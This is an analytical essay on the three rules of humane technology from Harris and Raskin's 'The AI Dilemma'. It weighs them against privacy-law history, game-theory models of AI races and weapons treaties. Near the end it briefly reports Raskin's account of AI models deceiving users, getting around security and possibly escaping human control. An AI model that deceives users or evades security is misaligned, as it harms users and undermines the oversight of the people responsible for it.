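# The three rules of humane technology in Harris and Raskin's "The AI Dilemma"

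## What are the three rules, and does a new technology create new responsibilities?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin stated the three rules of humane technology in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in early 2023. The first is that "when you invent a new technology, you uncover a new class of responsibility". The second is that "if that technology confers power, it will start a race". The third is that "if you do not coordinate, the race will end in tragedy".

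Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist before he began campaigning against apps that compete for attention. Raskin is an interface designer who invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material as the reader moves down a page. They founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a San Francisco nonprofit, with Randima Fernando in 2018, and all three appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. According to the Center for Humane Technology's web page *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry came to the center with their concerns in the spring of 2023. Harris and Raskin turned these concerns into slides. According to the notes to the podcast version, Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *The AI Dilemma*, the pair showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

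The recorded version of the talk dates from March 9, 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The podcast edition, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), came out on March 24. By March 31, a blogger had recommended the talk in Boing Boing's *The A. I. Dilemma* (2023), but cautioned that a few weeks of AI news had already dated it.

In the talk, Harris speaks of "three rules of technology". A follow-up episode on April 6, Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight* (2023), added the word "humane". Raskin credits the word to his father, Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple and used "humane" for technology that responds to human needs and allows for human frailties.

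Harris and Raskin build much of the talk on a comparison between social media, which they call humanity's "first contact" with AI, and generative systems such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which they call "second contact". Social media uses what Raskin labels "curation AI", the ranking software behind a feed, which predicts the photo or video most likely to keep a person scrolling. Harris told the audience that its engineers only wanted to maximize engagement, and that nobody intended the addiction, polarization and false news that he says resulted. Generative systems produce text, images and voices instead of choosing among things people have made. The speakers say humanity lost the first encounter and has a short time to do better at the second.

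The time is short because of entanglement, Harris and Raskin's word for the point at which society depends on a technology so much that it is hard to regulate. Harris's examples are a teenager who has no social life without a Snapchat or Instagram account and a journalist who cannot work without Twitter. The speakers use "race" and "coordination" consistently enough, though without defining them. A race is a competition in which each party moves faster or takes more risk than it would if the others held back. Coordination is any arrangement, from an informal norm to a law or treaty, in which rivals limit what they do on condition that the others do too.

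The blog post *Uncovering a new class of responsibilities* (2023) lists the rules and presents them as a chain in which failing to respond to the first ends in the tragedy of the third. This is a fair reading of the talk. It also relies heavily on the first rule, which Harris and Raskin support almost entirely by example.

### A claim about law and a claim about inventors

The oldest example is the camera. Raskin told the audience that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet*, he added the "right to be forgotten", which nobody needed "until the internet could remember us forever".

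The other examples come from AI. Researchers trained a model to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at solely from fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. Another lab had people watch video clips and used a model to roughly describe their thoughts in words. Raskin remarked that no law covers a right to one's own thoughts because nobody had needed to protect them before. Another example was deepfakes, including software that could continue a person's speech from a three-second sample. Harris imagined the Chinese government using TikTok to give every American a filter that speaks in Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's voice, and Raskin said none of that would be illegal.

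These cases support the legal claim that a new technology can harm people in ways no existing rule forbids, because nobody could do those things before. When Raskin returned to the rule at the end of the talk, he added a duty. He said it is "your responsibility as that technologist" to help uncover the new responsibilities and to create the language, philosophy and laws for them, since they will not appear automatically. One can accept the legal claim and reject the duty. For example, someone might think that cameras made privacy law necessary but that working it out was a job for judges and legislators, not Kodak.

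The speakers' claim that "we don't have laws against those things" was close to true of American federal law in March 2023 but false as a general statement. One of the talk's examples is a caller who clones a child's voice to get a social security number from the parents. The software defeats the parents' way of recognizing their child, but fraud was a crime long before voice cloning existed. Some newer laws also applied to the technology. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish, shortly before an election, deepfake videos intended to sway it, and California gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity.

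### The camera and the right to privacy

The privacy story is the best evidence Harris and Raskin have for the first rule, so its accuracy matters. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. George Eastman had put the first Kodak on sale two years earlier. Warren and Brandeis did complain of "instantaneous photographs", along with the gossip press, and one passage fits Raskin's rule almost exactly. They reasoned that as long as a portrait required the subject to sit for it, contract or trust law could give enough protection, because the photographer had at least implicitly agreed not to misuse the picture. Once a stranger could take a photograph unnoticed, there was no agreement to enforce, so the victim needed a remedy that did not depend on one.

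Raskin was wrong, however, to say that Brandeis had to invent the right "essentially from scratch". Warren and Brandeis set out to show that the common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case, already protected privacy under other names. English courts had long stopped people from publishing other people's private letters. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), a court stopped a publisher from circulating even a catalog that described etchings Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own amusement. Property rights in the etchings could not easily explain a ban on describing them, so Warren and Brandeis argued that the judges must have been protecting something else. They identified it with a right "to be let alone", a phrase they borrowed from the judge Thomas Cooley.

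In the later interview Raskin described Brandeis as a Supreme Court justice inventing the idea of privacy and "adding it to the Constitution". Brandeis joined the Court in 1916, more than 25 years after the article, which dealt with lawsuits against newspapers and photographers, not with the Constitution. In a 1928 dissent about wiretapping, he did argue that the Constitution protects people against such intrusions by the government, but a dissent has no legal force. No amendment contains the word "privacy", and the Court recognized a constitutional right to it only in 1965, in a case about contraception.

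The first rule still holds in a more modest form. A new technology can remove the practical conditions that an older protection relied on, and someone then has to restate the protection so that it works without them. The right to be forgotten has a similar history. In 2010 a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, complained that Google searches for his name still turned up old notices about foreclosure proceedings on his home. The EU's highest court sided with him in 2014, relying on a 1995 data protection directive that predates Google. The EU later wrote the right into its General Data Protection Regulation. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) argue in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* that generative AI is now undermining that right, because information that was once fairly easy to remove remains in the models.

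This history is less helpful in showing that inventors have a duty. Two lawyers identified the new responsibility that came with the camera. An aggrieved citizen, a Spanish regulator and a court did the same for the search engine, and Google fought them. These cases are good evidence that somebody has to find the new responsibility, but hardly any evidence that the inventor will. Raskin could reply that this is exactly his complaint. He says in the interview that civil engineers take tests and doctors swear an oath, while software developers do neither, although he thinks they have more power. Leaving the job to others was also slow. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognize a right to privacy for a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertisements. The state legislature changed the law the next year, fifteen years after the first Kodak.

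### Whether anyone can see the harm in time

A duty to find an invention's harms means little if nobody can find them early enough to act on them. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, people and firms have organized themselves around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. The legal philosopher John Danaher has discussed a closely related problem, the "anticipatory gap" in regulation, on the podcast Pondering AI.

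Entanglement is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, and Harris and Raskin want society to act before it sets in. Yet they also give reasons to doubt that anyone knows enough to act that early. They said that AI models keep acquiring abilities that surprise their makers, and that people discovered ChatGPT's research-grade knowledge of chemistry only after OpenAI had shipped it to 100 million users. A company that cannot tell what its model can do cannot list the responsibilities that come with it. Harris and Raskin proposed presuming such systems unsafe until their makers show otherwise, and so slowing their release to the public. Collingridge also put little faith in better forecasting. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that a society can easily reverse once they turn out to be mistakes.

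Late correction does sometimes work. In a June 2026 episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, *What Do We Mean by Humane Tech?*, Fernando gives the example of car safety, which carmakers at first had little interest in spending money on. Public anger over traffic deaths then got manufacturers, insurers and regulators to address the problem, and penalties and traffic codes followed. Few technologies are more entangled with daily life than the car, so entanglement cannot make regulation impossible. But Fernando worries that AI companies that release products now and fix them later may break what a society needs to do the fixing. Raskin's example is the ability to know what is true. Cars did not pose this problem, because crashes never made it harder for a legislature to find out how many people had died.

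Raskin's practical proposal for inventors is "yellow teaming". In red teaming, a common practice in computer security, a team plays the malicious user and looks for ways to abuse a product before release. A yellow team looks for the harm a product will do even when nobody abuses it, because the market rewards the wrong thing. Raskin would like technologists to stop calling consequences "unintended" and to call most of them "unconsidered". Lasiuk (2025) describes the process in *Build AI responsibly with the Yellow Teaming methodology and LLM assistant*, a post for the chip designer Arm. Developers answer a set of questions about the product's effects on the business, users and society, then use the answers to revise the design requirements and measures of success.

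This answers perhaps half of Collingridge's dilemma, because incentives are often visible well before effects. A company that earns more the longer people stay will adopt any feature that makes them stay longer. Anyone could have worked that out in 2006, when Raskin designed infinite scroll to spare readers a click. Social media companies adopted it, and in the 2026 episode he estimated that it wastes something like 100,000 human lifetimes every week. He calls the damage from social media "perfectly predictable".

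That is easy to say in hindsight. Lasiuk traces yellow teaming partly to an essay on progress by The Consilience Project. The main case in *Part I* is artificial fertilizer, which allowed farmers to feed many more people and had far-reaching effects on human health and the biosphere. Chemists in the 1910s seem unlikely to have foreseen most of those effects by answering a questionnaire about incentives. Lasiuk's worked example, a hypothetical app that turns a group chat into a pop song, illustrates the method but doesn't test it. A proper test would require yellow teams to write down predictions before a launch and someone to score them years later.

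Foreseeing a harm also does not give an engineer the power to prevent it. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, noticed that the recommendations kept steering viewers toward more extreme videos. He proposed different algorithms, and seven other engineers each gave him at least a week's help. He recalled that management answered every time, "We just care about watch time." Raskin's favorite illustration is of a chief executive with the same problem. He imagines Mark Zuckerberg yellow-teaming Facebook in 2012, foreseeing a race to the bottom, and realizing that a less careful rival would beat him if he held back alone. The imaginary Zuckerberg therefore uses his money and connections to get rules that bind every platform. A company that takes the first rule seriously soon needs the coordination described in the third.

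The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images, is a recent case in which legislators caught up with a technology. A lack of foresight did not hold them back, since Harris had named "exponential blackmail and revenge porn" among the coming harms in March 2023. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Between the two dates, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced non-consensual nudes that caused what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described as global outrage. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the bill, said in the Parliament's press release *AI Act* that the apps hurt "real people, overwhelmingly women".

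*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must also build in adequate safeguards before they enter the EU market. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. So for this one harm, the duty Raskin assigned to technologists is now a legal requirement.

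Nudification was a comparatively easy harm to legislate against. Each image has an identifiable victim, and no school, newspaper or bank had come to depend on nudification apps, so almost nobody stood to lose anything they could defend in public. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, the same regulation gave industry up to 16 extra months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where many companies already had products to protect.

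## Does power start a race, and must a race without coordination end in tragedy?

Nudification apps were easy to ban because almost nobody lost anything by the ban. The second and third rules deal with harder cases, in which whoever holds back falls behind. According to these rules, a technology that confers power gives each party a reason to get it first, and the parties will then take risks that leave all of them worse off unless they agree on limits. Harris and Raskin add that no single player can stop such a race. Harris said that AI companies were in the race "not because they want to be" and that the way out was a negotiated agreement.

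This is a forgiving view of the companies. It puts their executives in the position of Raskin's imaginary Zuckerberg, who would lose too much by holding back alone. Whether they really are in that position depends on what they would lose with each choice. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can make this precise.

### Two developers and a disaster

Suppose two developers are building the same powerful system, and each can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 10. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and if both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. Speed also risks a disaster, in which neither gets the prize and each developer loses L. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 0.2 if one is fast and 0.3 if both are.

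If both developers are careful, each can expect 5. If only one is fast, the fast one can expect 8 − 0.2L and the careful one −0.2L. If both are fast, each can expect 3.5 − 0.3L. The table shows what one developer can expect at three values of L.

| Cost of disaster (L) | Careful, rival careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 |
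| 20 | 5 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 50 | 5 | −2 | −10 | −11.5 |

When L is 10, going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore go fast and expect 0.5 each, although they could have expected 5 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if they had both kept quiet. Harris and Raskin's rules fit this game well. The prize starts the race, and a developer that became careful alone would see its expected result fall from 0.5 to −2. An agreement to be careful needs someone to enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

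When L is 20, each developer does best by matching the other. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. If both developers are careful, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both are fast. Coordination is much easier here because nobody gains by cheating a partner who keeps the deal, so each side only has to believe that the other will keep it.

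When L is 50, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. There is no race, even though the technology is as powerful as before and nobody has coordinated. With these numbers, going fast is always better when L is below 15, and being careful is always better when L is above 35.

However, developers act on the risk they believe in, and they may disagree about it. Say L is 20, but one developer thinks the chances of disaster are half as large as they really are. By its own estimate, going fast against a careful rival is worth 7 and being careful is worth 5. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 1.25 and being careful is worth −2. So it races whatever its rival does. The other developer has the right numbers and expects this, and its best reply is to race as well. Because one developer's optimism is enough to make both race, agreement about the danger is a large part of coordination.

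### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) predates the talk and contains the best-known model of an AI race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

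A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning, but also takes on a little more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ divided by the product of e and the number of teams. If that is more than 1, every team is completely safe. The next table applies the paper's formulas with a μ of 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

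| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

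The surprise is that knowledge hurts. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader needs only enough safety cuts to make the runner-up give up, and if the runner-up is close, that means cutting nearly everything. (When both capability and enmity are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is never worse than either.)

This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck and found public information more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, public information lowers the risk among rivals who learn they are far apart by more than it raises the risk among rivals who learn they are close.

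Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further and find that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms build up capabilities while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The models disagree because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, while these firms watch each other and respond, which seems a better description of a race that lasts years.

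Armstrong and his coauthors also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which nearly guarantees a race. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption and, with firms that care only about profit, get the same three ranges as the worked game. At low risk the firms can only race, at high risk they can only hold back, and in between either is possible.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two rival states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find a fourth possibility when the rivals are unequal. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only chance to overtake.

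Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that hits everybody deters no one, however large it is, because it hits a player who waits as hard as one who races and so cancels out when the player compares the two. In the worked game, this would hold if the chance of disaster were 0.3 whether one developer was fast or both were. Against a fast rival, going fast would then be better by 3.5 however large L became. But if the second fast developer adds any risk, as in the original numbers, a large enough L still deters that developer from going fast.

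Tan's argument also applies to a race already under way. With the same altered odds, two developers who are still careful have no reason to speed up once L is above about 7. Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model rivals choosing before the race begins and find that restraint can be stable. If both models are right, Harris and Raskin have a good reason to want coordination early.

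### The race for attention

The speakers' own evidence for the two rules is social media, where they describe a "race to the bottom of the brainstem". Platforms have clearly raced to match each other's features. Instagram copied Snapchat's disappearing Stories in 2016 and answered TikTok with Reels in 2020, and YouTube launched Shorts soon afterwards. It is less clear how much of the harm comes from racing, because a company that sells advertising earns more from longer visits even without competitors. A monopolist might well have adopted infinite scroll too.

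Researchers also disagree about the harm. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied in *Nature* that he had mistaken correlation for cause, and that young people who already have problems may use the platforms more.

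Some studies get closer to causes. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to study its effect on students' mental health, which got worse after the site arrived. This is good evidence that Facebook did harm, but it fits Harris and Raskin's argument poorly, because the site did not yet have a news feed, let alone one that software ranked to hold attention. The economists suspected that students were comparing themselves unfavorably with their peers.

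Guess and colleagues (2023) tested ranking directly in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Around the 2020 American election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to see an effect, and changing one person's feed does not change what everyone else has learned to post. Still, Harris lists the "breakdown of democracy" among the results of social media, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that some users suffer.

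In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). She said that she had been hooked on the platforms since childhood and that this had worsened her psychological problems. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because American law shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

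In its notes to an episode on this verdict and another in New Mexico, the Center for Humane Technology suggested that the era of "tech impunity" may be ending. The Los Angeles verdict supports the claim that engagement features can injure someone. But the jury decided only what harmed one woman, not what social media does to teenagers on average or whether the companies would have built the same features without rivals.

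### Technologies that people held back

When the Center for Humane Technology released its episode on the three rules, it recommended *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which questions how often races are unavoidable. Grace objects to calling any rivalry over a dangerous technology an arms race. If building the technology always destroys everyone, the existence of other builders is no reason to build it. If it destroys everyone half the time, each player in her game does best by doing what the other does, as in the stag hunt.

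Grace also built a rough spreadsheet model in which racing can be a mistake even against an opponent who works only on speed. In one version, AI without adequate safety has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The best response to such an opponent is to work only on safety, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. Grace puts little trust in the model and uses it mainly to show that intuitions about races are unreliable.

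She argues from history that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Researchers observed the halt until scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the next year. Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies have remained rare in countries with very different governments. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

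These cases are good evidence that people don't build everything they can, but weaker evidence against the second rule, which covers only technologies that confer power. A country that clones people gains little over its neighbors for at least twenty years, so weapons are a fairer test of the rule.

Harris's example in the talk is the atomic bomb. He said that someone in 1944 would have expected the world to end or every country to have the bomb, but only nine countries do. That is the usual count, and it includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build the bomb. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), describes the bargain as one in which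 each member complies only as long as the others do. Members are often unsure whether the others are complying, and the treaty's record helps to reassure them. The treaty is therefore a stag hunt, and it has lasted more than fifty years. It did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building up their arsenals, which together held more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

Harris also compared the public deployment of AI to testing nuclear weapons above ground. In 1963 the Americans, Soviets and British agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect a test from far away. They did not ban underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests. The talk's proposal for AI is similar, since it would slow public releases while research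 continued.

A technology that confers power can start a race even when the rival has quit or is far behind. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets cheated by secretly building an enormous weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists cited the chance that the United States would catch up as a reason to put performance before safety. But President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969. The American atomic bomb project also began as a race, against a German program that never came close to a bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

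### Coordination without a treaty

The word "tragedy" in the third rule recalls "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science* by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole profit, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. He proposed private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as remedies, and by the latter he mostly meant law.

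In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many real commons that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared alpine meadow than he could feed through the winter. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. This was easy to enforce because a fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user there. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

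Ostrom also studied commons that failed. The successful groups tended to have clear membership, ways to watch one another, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offenses. A handful of AI developers could easily meet the first condition. Watching one another is harder when a company can keep its best model secret. Escalating penalties are the most doubtful condition, because they only work if the group can survive a first offense and punish the offender afterward. That is usually possible when a fisher cheats, but it may not be if an AI developer gains a decisive technological lead or causes a catastrophe.

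### What "power" and "tragedy" leave open

Harris and Raskin never define "power". Penicillin gave doctors power over infections that were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Yet Grace points out that Fleming discovered it in 1928 and the first serious effort to make it a drug came only in 1939. One could reply that penicillin gave nobody power over a rival. Restricting "power" to power over rivals is sensible, and the enmity in the 2013 model is one way to measure it. But if "power" means only whatever makes people race, the second rule is true by definition.

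"Tragedy" has a similar problem. If it means that everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, every prisoner's dilemma ends in one. If it means a catastrophe, the rule is too strong even for the game that fits it best, since with an L of 10 the two fast developers avoid disaster 70% of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the moon without agreeing to slow down. Haste contributed to the deaths of three astronauts and a cosmonaut in 1967, and two years later people walked on the moon. Most people would not call that race a tragedy, though the families of the dead might. Harris and Raskin also don't say when the tragedy will come, so they can always answer that a race that has gone well so far isn't over.

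## How have the rules been used to argue for slowing or coordinating AI?

Harris and Raskin wanted to act before the outcome of the AI race was known, but their request was modest. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said near the end of the talk. He wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and to be responsible for proving them safe, as makers of drugs and airplanes are. In dozens of phone calls, AI safety researchers had told the pair that slower deployment would help most.

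Harris and Raskin also relayed two proposals that they connected with a recent leak. Thirteen days before the talk, Meta had released a language model to researchers who filled in a form, and within days it was on the message board 4chan. The first proposal, based on the "know your customer" rule in banking, would make a company check who is getting access to a model. The second would make the company liable if its model leaks and someone misuses it. Raskin compared this to parents paying for what their child breaks in a supermarket.

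A law imposing these duties on every company would be a form of coordination, because no company would lose ground to a less careful rival. But it would mostly coordinate releases. Harris told the audience, "You can still do your research as fast as possible," and said they could keep the lead over China. The race to build more capable models would therefore continue, and slower deployment would not protect against a model that does damage before its release. The speakers had set aside the scenario in which AI becomes smarter than people and escapes human control, though they called it a real concern.

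Two weeks later, Harris signed a more demanding proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly.

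A pause in training covers more of the danger than a delay in deployment, but it is harder to check because releases are public and outsiders can't easily tell what a company is training. No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for one, although he had incorporated a new AI company in Nevada earlier that month. This illustrates the second rule, that a technology that confers power starts a race.

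### Losing to China

Harris raised the objection himself, asking, "aren't we just going to lose to China?" He first replied that America would lose by deploying AI recklessly, because this would damage society as social media had, and a democracy cannot function in an incoherent culture. This reply relies on the claim that social media harms democracy, which is the weakest part of the case against social media. It also leaves out any economic or military gains from using AI early.

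He added that the Chinese government considered language models unsafe and was not releasing them to its own people. Raskin explained that the government could not stop the models from talking about Tiananmen Square. This account of China was soon out of date. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie a week after the talk and opened it to the public on August 31, 2023. Before the public release, Baidu needed approval under new rules that required a security assessment. The rules were largely about censorship, which makes them a poor model for a democracy, but they show that a country can require a review before release and still compete in AI.

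Raskin replied that China often follows American labs and depends on their open models, so slower American releases would slow China too. The Center for Humane Technology repeated the point two months later in *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), an episode on five misconceptions about AI. In the episode's notes, the Center writes that the "overzealous" Western race helps China catch up, and that the race should be about "who can safely harness AI within their society".

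By 2026 the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranked first among open models on an independent index on December 3. Amazon had released its own open model on December 1, pitching it as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Holding back American open models would therefore do much less to slow China than Raskin expected in 2023.

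Chinese labs may still learn from American releases in another way. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes American accusations that China has been distilling closed American models, which means training other models on their answers. A lab can only distill a model that it can question, so Raskin's conclusion that public releases help China may be partly right even though his reason no longer holds. The identity checks he mentioned would be a better remedy than slower deployment for everyone. CSIS also estimates that America's technical lead is a matter of months, so the objection has more force now if slowing down also means slowing research.

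### Coordination by self-interest

In April 2026 the Center for Humane Technology published *The AI Roadmap*, a broader set of demands with seven principles. The sixth is that AI should have internationally agreed limits. The center argues that governments and companies both excuse recklessness by reasoning that "if we don't build it, someone else will", but that AI that escapes human control, or escalates a conflict faster than people can respond, would destabilize the political and economic systems governments are trying to strengthen. The center also objects that there are no limits on when and how companies build AI, so its position is now closer to the pause letter than to the talk.

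Harris said in the accompanying podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, that laws have to bind everyone caught in "multipolar traps", where each party does something harmful for fear of losing to another that will. Camille Carlton, the center's policy director, answered companies that cite competition with China to argue against state laws. She said most of the state bills deal with things like chatbots, and asked how a chatbot was helping America in the race. Her argument works well for rules about chatbots that befriend teenagers, but less well for independent safety tests before release, which the center also wants and which could delay models that matter to an army or an intelligence service.

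Raskin made a more ambitious argument in June, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*. He expects "coordination by self-interest" between the United States and China, rather than goodwill. He described recent cases in which AI models deceived their users or got around security, and said that no president who understood them would be pleased. He argued that the weapon countries think they are racing for is something they cannot control. He said the game theory changes once the fear "of all of us losing" becomes greater than "the fear of me losing to you".

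The worked game with two developers can change in two ways. A disaster can be worse, which raises L, or winning by speed can be worth less, because the winner gets a system it can't fully control. Suppose L stays at 10, where both developers race, but the prize is worth 5 instead of 10 to a fast winner and still 10 to a careful one. Being careful is now the better choice against a careful rival, worth 5 compared with 2 for going fast (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10). Going fast is still better against a fast rival, worth −1.25 compared with −2 for being careful.

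The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, which happens as soon as the fast winner's prize falls below 8.75. Even moderate doubts about control are enough to lower it that far. But the prize has to fall below about 2.9 before a developer will hold back whatever its rival does. Between these two values, self-interest makes an agreement easy to keep but doesn't guarantee that developers will reach one.

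The players also have to believe the danger is real and know that the others believe it too. Raskin said that when he asked a room of 100 or 200 people at the United Nations who had heard of his examples, two or three raised their hands. His model for changing this is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that depressed Ronald Reagan. Raskin credits it with helping to bring about the "Reykjavik accords". The 1986 summit in Reykjavik ended without an agreement, although it helped lead to a missile treaty the next year.

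Raskin's own account of the AI companies raises a serious difficulty for this argument. He says that people inside them expect AI to escape control once it is smart enough, and that the closer a company gets to that point, the more powerful its weapons become. He says they plan to get there first, then turn around and stop everyone else, which he calls the "Mission Impossible plan". People who think like this already race because they fear uncontrollable AI, and that fear will lead them to restraint only if they doubt that they can stop in time.

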